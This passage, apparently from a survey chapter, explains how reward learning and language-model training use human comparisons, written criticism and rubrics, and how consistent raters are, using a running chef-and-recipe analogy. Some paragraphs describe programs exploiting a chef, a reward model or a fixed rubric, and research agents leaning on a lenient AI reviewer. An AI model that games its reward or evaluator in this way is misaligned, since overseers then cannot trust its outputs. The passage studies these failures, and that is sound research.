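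The proof assumes that all the answers reflect a single reward function and that this function is among the learner's candidates. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, given the difference in reward. Wang and colleagues doubt this independence when they discuss ranking many items at once, since a person is unlikely to judge identical copies of the same pair independently. For example, a chef who remembers yesterday's answer will probably repeat it.

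The slope $\alpha$ must be above zero, so the chef must sometimes waver. A chef who never wavers might always prefer a perfect cake to a decent one, and a decent one to a burnt one. Recipe X gives a perfect cake half the time and a burnt one half the time, while recipe Y always gives a decent cake. If the perfect, decent and burnt cakes are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, recipe X is better, with an average of 0.25. If they are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, recipe X averages −0.25 and recipe Y is better. Both sets of values fit every comparison this chef makes between finished cakes, so those comparisons can't show which recipe is better.

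A chef who sometimes picks the decent cake over the perfect one reveals more than a chef who never does, because the frequency of such choices shows how far apart the two cakes are in value. But the learner can work out that distance only if it knows the curve relating differences in reward to the frequency of choices. Wang and colleagues describe three outcomes where the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a different curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If the outcomes are cakes, a recipe that produces the best one 61% of the time and the worst one 39% of the time is slightly worse than a sure middle cake under the Bradley-Terry rewards, but slightly better under the others.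 Nobody knows the true curve for a real chef, and the Bradley-Terry model is popular partly because it is convenient.

The guarantee is also weak for long tasks. If two attempts can differ by up to 10 in total reward, the Bradley-Terry curve is almost flat at the largest differences, so the limit on the number of comparisons is nearly 20 million times higher than when they can differ by at most 1. Wang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis would lower this limit, and the 2017 experiments needed only hundreds or thousands of answers.

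People's preferences may also be circular. A chef might prefer cake A to cake B for its crumb, B to C for its flavour and C to A for its looks, and no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences. Wang and colleagues show that a program can then aim for a "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If the three preferences are equally strong, this policy makes each cake a third of the time. That suits a system that writes many different replies, but is less useful to a bakery that wants one recipe.

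The theorem assumes that the environment is still available and only its reward is missing, so it does not support replacing the environment. The person compares attempts that the algorithm has carried out in the environment, and the theorem assumes that the answers reflect the true reward of those attempts. In the kitchen example, "as many trials as ordinary reinforcement learning" would mean baking that many cakes. If we treat writing the recipe as the whole task, with no baking, the theorem still holds, but the reward behind the answers is then the chef's own estimate, $V_E$. The loop is therefore guaranteed only to find a recipe that the chef rates nearly as highly as any other.

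### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

In the usual model, a person adds up the reward visible in each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that people more often judge how good the decisions were. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it by the end. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves away with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the total reward and the speeding does not, so the usual model predicts that people will tend to prefer the first clip.

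The alternative is to score a clip by its regret. When each action has one certain result, the regret of a clip with $T$ steps is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$. A clip in which every decision was the best available has a regret of zero, even if it started in a terrible position. Marklund and Van Roy's formula also credits a clip with the value of the state in which it ends, but regret subtracts the value of the starting state as well. The driver who swerved therefore isn't marked down for having started close to the wall.

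In the delivery-game experiment, 50 people gave 1,812 usable comparisons. The average loss in predicting them was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. Neither model predicts individual answers well. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, so the choice between them matters most when a judge sees only part of what happens.

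Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge decisions but the software assumes that they add up rewards. In that case the software learns something other than the reward. It learns an estimate of the advantage, which is the value of an action compared with the best action available in the same state:

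$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. Suppose the recipe program now makes one edit at a time. If the best available edit is to add lemon zest, its advantage is 0, and doubling the baking powder might have an advantage of −3.

Using a perfect estimate of advantage as if it were reward does no harm. The highest possible total is 0, and the program can get it only by choosing a best action every time, which also maximizes the true reward. The program also learns faster, because it finds out at once whether each step was right. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

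Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score, so an imperfect estimate can cause strange behaviour. Suppose adding a pinch of salt and removing it each have a true score of −0.1. If all the scores are 0.5 too high, each edit scores 0.4, so the program gains 0.8 by doing both and does best by repeating them forever. If all the scores are 0.5 too low, every edit scores below zero, and the program stops while the recipe still needs work.

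Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with computer-generated preferences. They compared programs that treated the advantage as reward with programs that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in only 75 runs. By checking whether a loop could earn a positive total reward, the researchers correctly predicted which program would do better in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, helps to set the constant near its proper value, though not perfectly.

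The simpler method, taking the action with the highest advantage, also needs no further trials in the environment once the advantages are known. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting an expert as a full replacement for the environment. If the chef's comparisons reflect true advantages, they already account for what the oven would do, and the program can choose edits without baking anything. TAMER similarly chose whichever action its trainer would approve of most.

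But an advantage is much harder to judge than a reward. To judge it correctly, the chef must know how good a cake each half-finished recipe could still produce. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that people recognise the best behaviour less reliably in domains where they are less expert. Advantages also depend on the environment. If the bakery buys a new oven, customers will still like the same cakes, but the chef's old verdicts about which edits lead to them may be wrong.

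The same question arises in RLHF for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply ended the conversation, although the user may well answer. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes little sense if raters score only the reply in front of them, since a good reply can matter mainly for what comes next. It makes sense if the raters' judgements are advantages, which already take the rest of the conversation into account. Both interpretations lead to the same training code and the same chatbot, so the success of chatbots is not evidence that raters were looking ahead.

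### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF for language models:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

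Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the outputs of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

A formula gives the policy that best meets this goal:

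$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy writes each reply as often as before, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can use the formula directly. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

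$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given request. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another, just as a constant does. Let $\hat{r}(x,y)$ be the other term, computed for the policy that is being trained. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself, where $y^+$ is the reply that the person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected:

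$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\hat{r}(x,\,y^-) - \hat{r}(x,\,y^+)}\right)$$

Suppose the original model writes two replies equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If people prefer one of them 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1, and the best policy writes that reply $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other. DPO moves the probabilities towards that ratio without using an explicit reward function.

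Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as or better than the standard method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But DPO changes very little for the chef. It uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the policy would learn a mistaken belief about yoghurt just as a reward model would.

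DPO does change the step of asking the expert for new comparisons. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it generates no new answers during fine-tuning, which saves computing. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, as the failed Pong program did. Developers can reduce the risk of a similar failure by running several rounds, with new outputs and new comparisons in each.

### How developers use comparisons now

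By 2026, DPO had become a standard alternative to the older method for open-weight models (those anyone can download), according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The older method is still in use, and large systems usually repeat its steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

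Comparisons now have a narrower role. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert divides the training that comes after a language model's initial stage into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests by showing it good answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF and DPO, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves the model on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics. Developers now use a reliable check where one exists, and use preferences for much of the rest.

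In many systems, people no longer make the comparisons either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a general shift from human labels towards feedback from AI models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, places preference tuning between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the "chosen" reply and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the "rejected" one, on the assumption that the larger model's reply was better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner.

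Some developers use human preferences less directly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses people's choices between research reports to train a model to write marking criteria for each new question. Those criteria then supply the reward. A bakery could similarly use the chef's comparisons to learn a checklist for each type of cake. The chef could read and correct the checklist, which is harder to do with a reward model that returns only a number.

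## Using the expert's written criticism to revise each candidate

A comparison shows the program which of two recipes is better, but not why. The chef usually has a reason and could write it down. In the loop closest to the original argument, the chef reads one recipe and writes a comment such as "there is too much yoghurt for this much flour, so the middle will sink". A language model reads the recipe and the comment and writes a new version, which goes back to the chef. This loop uses no reward model, and in its simplest form the language model isn't trained either, so only the recipe changes.

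### What a comment adds to a verdict

A written comment can carry more information than a choice between two recipes, which carries at most one bit. If the recipes differ in ten ingredients, any of the ten could be the reason for the chef's choice, and the program may need many more choices to find which ingredient mattered. The comment about yoghurt gives the ingredient, the direction of the change and the fault the chef expects.

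Written criticism also reveals the chef's belief, which a bare choice between recipes would hide. "The middle will sink" is a prediction that the bakery can test by baking one cake, and a food chemist can dispute it without baking any. The drawback is that a mistaken comment takes effect at once. If the chef is wrong about yoghurt, the next recipe will contain the mistake, whereas one mistaken comparison among hundreds shifts a reward model only slightly.

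Comments also take more of the expert's time. The people who rated the robot clips made each comparison in seconds, and each one helped to score every later clip. A comment takes minutes to write and applies to one recipe. Because the chef can review only a few recipes, the program has few chances to exploit the chef. Training against a reward model can search a huge number of outputs for one that the model overrates, but the program gets only a dozen tries with a chef who reads a dozen recipes.

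### Eureka, with and without a person

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, built a loop that improves reward functions for simulated robots. Its candidates are short programs that turn a robot's position and movement into a reward. The automatic version works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator code that lists what the robot can sense, and writes 16 reward programs.
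2. Reinforcement learning trains a robot in the simulator on each program.
3. The simulator scores each trained robot on the task itself. For a running humanoid, the score is its forward speed.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program and a report on how its training went, and writes 16 new ones.

Each search produced 80 programs over five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human specialists on 83% of the 29 tasks.

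The report in step 4 lists how each part of the reward changed during training. In one run, a pair of robot hands was learning to catch an object, and the part of the reward that depended on the object's rotation stayed at about 2.2 throughout. The training was making no progress on rotation, so GPT-4 rewrote that part. A success rate alone would not have shown which part to rewrite.

When Ma and colleagues cut the report down to the task score, average performance fell by 28.6% across the nine tasks in one of their two test sets, and by more on the more complex robots. GPT-4 received the task score in both conditions, so the drop came from the missing diagnosis. A language model evidently revises better when the feedback includes what went wrong, although in this test the diagnosis came from measurements and not from a person.

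The researchers then replaced the report with a person's words. The task was to make a humanoid run, and GPT-4 wrote only one program per round. The person watched the trained robot and commented in everyday language:

| Round | What the person saw | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moved by squat jumps | Forward running |
| 2 | It walked like a duck, with its torso very low | Upright running |
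| 3 | It hopped along on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | The new program no longer penalised a low torso | The penalty back |

As the last comment indicates, each rewrite can undo an earlier repair, so the critic has to remember what has already been fixed, which comparisons do not require. The rewrite that removed the penalty also removed a reward for keeping the body high. Nobody mentioned the missing reward, and the final program still lacked it.

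Twenty students then watched two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with the person's comments and one of the robot from the best automatic search. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little slower. The automatic search had maximised forward speed, so the students' ranking differed from the task metric's. The robot they preferred is the worse one if the purpose was speed, but not if the purpose was to run like a person, which the metric didn't measure. Neither ranking shows which purpose is the right one. Ma and colleagues also call the preferred gait safer and more stable, but they judged this by looking at it.

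The person judged behaviour they could see, because a simulator had trained each robot and shown how it moved. For the chef, this would mean tasting a cake after every rewrite. Still, the person needed only five trained robots, while a single automatic search used 80. The two versions pursued different goals, so the experiment does not show that four comments can replace 75 extra trials. It does suggest that the chef could work with fewer cakes than the original argument assumes, since a bakery that cannot bake hundreds can probably bake five.

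### How much of the improvement comes from the person

In-context preference learning (ICPL; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) keeps Eureka's reward programs but asks the person for choices instead of comments. A language model writes six reward programs, and a simulator trains a robot on each. The person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then reads the two programs behind those videos, along with automatic reports on training, and writes six more. Yu, Tan and colleagues count the person's work over five rounds as 49 comparisons.

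They compared this with three methods that train a reward model, and with a control in which the language model wrote 30 programs and got no feedback. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Best reward-model method, 15,000 comparisons | No feedback | ICPL, simulated person | ICPL, real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
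| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL cuts human effort by a factor of at least 30. The comparison with the reward-model methods is striking, but the control, which uses no human feedback, also beats them on every one of these tasks. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the language model's prior knowledge of robots and rewards. Feedback from real people clearly improved results on the Ant and Shadow hand tasks but added very little on the Humanoid and Allegro hand tasks, where the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

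Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. Picking the best and worst of six videos has 30 possible answers, so it provides at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. Five such rounds and a final choice among the five winners provide about 27 bits, whereas the comparisons provide up to 15,000. So few bits can only guide a model that can already produce good candidates. The chef example is a favourable case because a language model's training data includes thousands of cake recipes. In a field that the training data barely covers, the expert's remarks would have to supply the missing knowledge, and a few rounds would not be enough.

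People did make a difference when the task had no formula. Two volunteers guided a humanoid towards jumping "like a real human". The obvious measure, getting off the ground, favours an odd jump that lifts one leg and pushes off with the other. In the first round of one trial, the volunteer passed over the robots that did this and chose one that bent both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was jumping off both legs. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback. The first choice took some foresight, because the volunteer chose the movement that looked most promising over the one that had got furthest. But the volunteer could watch a video and knew from experience how a jump develops.

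Both loops were short. Eureka's critic wrote four comments, and ICPL's volunteers went through five or six rounds, well within the 10 to 20 generations that one person was expected to last when breeding pictures. Other limits may matter more than tiredness. Each ICPL round involved training new robots, so the volunteers waited several hours before they could answer again. Yu and colleagues also left out a robot dog meant to follow random commands, because people could not tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

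### Training on the revisions

A chef who corrects a language model's recipes may have to make the same correction repeatedly, because the corrections don't change the model. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a method from 2023, addresses this by training the model on its own revised outputs. A person comments on an output, the model writes several revisions, and another model selects the one that best follows the comment. Training on the selected revisions makes the original model more likely to write such outputs without a comment.

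On a summarising task, ILF worked better than training on summaries written by people. It did worse than a simple method in which a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. Combining the two worked best, so the comments and the comparisons each provided information that the other did not. ILF needs a person to comment on every new batch of outputs.

In a related experiment on computer code, people's comments identified more bugs than a language model's comments did. But the revised code was often correct even when the model's comment was irrelevant or wrong, because the reviser found the bug by itself. The same could happen in any such loop, so if a recipe improves after the chef criticises it, the criticism may not be the cause. The bakery could check by also asking the language model to revise the recipe without any comment and comparing the two revisions.

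*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm from bad comments. When all of a model's attempts at a mathematics problem fail, it receives written feedback and tries again, but it learns only if an automatic checker accepts some of the new answers. This raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks to 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for a standard method that used only the checker. A misleading comment wastes a few attempts but teaches the model nothing false. The chef's comments have no such filter, and a recipe that follows them exactly can still fail in the oven.

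### Turning criticism into written criteria

The chef could also write a checklist, called a rubric, instead of having a program infer one from comparisons. A language model could then apply the rubric to every recipe. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic check.

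In the simplest version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out, the reward for an output $y$ written in response to a request $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Say the chef gives a weight of 1 to having the right amount of baking powder, 0.7 to the oven temperature and 0.3 to clear instructions. A recipe that fails only on clarity scores 0.85, and one that fails only on baking powder scores 0.5. In their experiments, it worked slightly better to show a judge model the whole list and let it give one overall mark.

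Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge model's mark out of ten, without criteria | 23.9% |
| Criteria that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Criteria that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote after seeing a good answer | 35.9% |

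Explicit criteria helped a lot, but the doctors did not have to write them. A model wrote them at least as well when given a good answer to work from. An expert who finds it hard to state rules could therefore supply worked examples instead.

But the test measures how well the answers meet doctors' criteria, not whether patients would get better. The same language model judged the answers in both training and testing, so any quirks in its marking would have raised both scores.

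In a separate test, removing the criteria that warned about likely mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote these warnings could not foresee the mistakes that mattered. Comments on real drafts avoid this problem because they address actual mistakes in those drafts.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from such comments. A language model reads reviewers' margin notes on documents and drafts a rubric. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about other passages, and revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong. On a scale of 0 to 10, predictions for new documents averaged 2.90 without a rubric and 4.93 with the finished one. When a model revised weak drafts three times, the number of reference criteria they met rose by 4.30 with the rubrics and by 3.41 without them.

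Most of the improvement in prediction comes from artificial data. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so the method had a clear set of rules to recover. In one of these, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. The two tasks with naturally written comments improved much less, from 3.00 to 3.42 for one reviewer's notes on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for notes on essays. The proposal reviewer may have been responding to things that no short list of rules can capture, and a pastry chef could easily do the same.

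*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence that expert criteria can improve results in the world. Their program rewords a question so that a search engine will find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings by whether the documents found answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, checked these against set-aside expert grades, and combined them with an automatic measure of search quality. The share of questions with an answer among the first three documents rose from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%, while the automatic measure alone did not improve it.

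The gain is small, but it is in what the search engine found, not merely in the experts' approval. Bansal and colleagues did not rely on the rubric's own score because, as they point out, it is bound to rise during training. The experts had also seen what each rewording led to before they explained what made it good. By the same logic, the chef should write the checklist after tasting a few dozen of the program's cakes. Even then, anything missing from the checklist would affect every recipe, and the program could learn to exploit a list that stays fixed during training.

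### When the candidate is a piece of research

Software can check whether an experiment runs, but the main test of a research paper is what other researchers think of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering themselves.

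The authors wrote the questions, helped to set the budgets and graded the finished papers, but nobody sent their reviews back to the agents for another attempt, so this was not a failure of expert criticism. The only human request for a revision came from the organisers, who asked for clearer rewrites, and the papers still scored only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

The agents received criticism only from AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults the authors later found. For example, one author objected that the personality traits under study looked "hand-picked", and the AI review had used the same word. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but reported very little. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that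 had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed the fatal objections among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal. A chef who writes twelve remarks on a recipe should say which flaw would ruin the cake. The agents also never started over, although they had the tools and more than half of their model budget left. A loop that only edits its latest candidate can fix a recipe with too much yoghurt, but it may never produce the replacement that a recipe built on a bad idea needs. Eureka and ICPL reduce this risk by generating several new candidates in every round.

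The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, and the researchers plan further tests with newer models. Because both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one. It also does not show what the authors' own criticism would have achieved. Testing that would mean returning their reviews to the agents, letting the agents start again, and asking different experts to grade the next version.

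## Testing whether the expert's judgements are stable enough to train on

A reward model is trained as if each of the chef's answers reflected one settled opinion. If the chef would have answered differently after lunch, or with the two recipes in the other order, the program learns partly from when and how the question was asked. The bakery can measure this before training by asking the chef some of the questions more than once.

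### Four checks

| Check | What the bakery does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the chef the same pair again a few days later | The chef has no settled preference between these recipes |
| Order | Swaps the recipes' places on the page | The chef favours a position |
| Wording | Describes the same recipes in other words | The chef reacts to the description |
| Second expert | Gives the same pairs to another chef | The chefs want different cakes, or expect different results |

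People quite often change their judgement when they see the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases, counting a move to "about the same" as a change. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

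If a person has a usual preference and goes against it with probability $q$, independently each time, two answers match with probability $(1-q)^2 + q^2$. Ignoring ties, a 68% match rate implies an error rate $q$ of 20%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which would give a match rate of about 90% on clear-cut pairs. The researchers dealt with the inconsistency by keeping only strong preferences. An improvement loop can't always do that, because late in the search most of the remaining recipes are close in quality.

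The order check matters because a chef who always picks the recipe on the left will pass the repeat check if the layout stays the same. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Wording can affect ratings even more. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found three pairs of requests in this data that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's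 safety controls and 0 to the other version. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so the exact percentage means little, but a gap of 100 points would be hard to explain even if the two requests differed slightly in meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking consistency by repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, so that each person judges 15 to 20 items twice. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. This many repeats is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful chefs by consistency. A chef who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

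### Agreement beyond chance

Two chefs will sometimes agree by luck, and how often depends on the question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each answered at random while still saying yes at their actual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

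Suppose two chefs each read 100 recipes and say whether the bakery should bake them:

| | Second chef says yes | Second chef says no |
|---|---|---|
| First chef says yes | 82 | 8 |
| First chef says no | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two chefs judge the same 100 recipes, each says yes to 90% of them, and they agree on 84. Chance alone would produce two yeses on 81% of the recipes and two noes on 1%, for 82% agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.11$. Now suppose the chefs compare 100 pairs of recipes instead, and each picks the left-hand recipe half the time. Chance agreement is then only 50%, so if they again agree on 84, kappa is 0.68.

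Good judges can still get a low kappa. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test scenarios. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time and kappa was exactly 0. Nearly every pair was acceptable, so the sample couldn't show whether they could spot a bad one. A bakery that runs this check should include some recipes it knows are bad.

Ties also affect the result. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of chatbot answers. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several judges and ratings on a scale. In 63% of their disagreements, however, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. So if two chefs disagree, the bakery should check whether they prefer different recipes or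 only differ in how large a difference must be before they report it.

A person's judgements can be stable over time even when other people disagree with them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between different people, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Each person seems to have had a stable idea of similarity that differed from other people's.

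### What people remember of their own choices

Wu asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. After half of the choices, Wu showed the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked why the person had picked it. In four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and the other 91% went unnoticed, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One person rejected an answer that wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it was shown as their choice.

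The result casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. The computer recorded each choice before the swap, and nobody chose again, so 91% is not an error rate for the labels. About 35% of the explanations fitted the person's original choice, which suggests that some people remembered it but did not object to the swap. Another 21% fitted the swapped-in answer, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. A chef who has to justify a verdict from memory might write a sensible reason for preferring the recipe they rejected, and a program that revises recipes from written comments would act on it. Keeping both recipes on the screen while the chef writes should help.

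In the same experiment, the workers' choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

Wu then measured what wrong labels do to a reward model, using 160,800 published comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu flipped a share of the labels at random, trained a model on the result, and tested it on 8,552 comparisons with their labels intact. The average margin, which is how far the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. Ordinary accuracy barely moved. These are the figures for the smaller model:

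| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from those of the model trained on unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a problem, because with enough data the ranking stays the same at any rate of random label flipping below 50%. If people prefer recipe A 73% of the time and 30% of the labels flip at random, A still wins $0.73 \times 0.7 + 0.27 \times 0.3 \approx 59\%$ of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.37.

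The changed verdicts are more worrying. At 30% corruption, the model had reversed one verdict in five. About 12 in every 100 went from right to wrong and about 8 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the change in the model.

Wu also flipped only the closest 30% of pairs, and that changed 40% of the verdicts. Flipping the clearest 30% changed 23%. People waver most on close pairs, but a chef who can't decide gets only about half of them wrong. Wu reversed all of them, which is a consistent bias and does much more harm than indecision.

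### When unsteady judges lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, so removing them would raise the average harm rating. Nobody had rated the same request twice in the PluriHarms data, so the team measured inconsistency indirectly. They compared how much a person's ratings varied across all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. On average, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half.

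Li, Mire and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The results in their appendix suggest a lower figure. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when the panels included only steadier raters, and on 11 requests when they included only less steady ones. The headline figure appears to add the two counts together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. They had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, where a small shift in ratings easily flips the verdict.

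Variation within a theme is also an imperfect measure of unsteadiness, because someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 may simply be good at telling them apart. The lean towards leniency could partly come from that. The study is still a good reason to check whether unsteady judges differ from steady ones before assuming that their errors cancel.

Clearer cases of instability come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, in which some people rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave the same "Hello" and polite reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 exact repeats whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 had no real opinion behind them and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. A chef comparing two recipes that differ by a gram of salt is in a similar position to the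 person rating the greeting, and should be able to answer "no preference".

A bakery probably can't identify steady judges from their CVs. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost nothing about who was inconsistent.

### Whether experts agree more than other people

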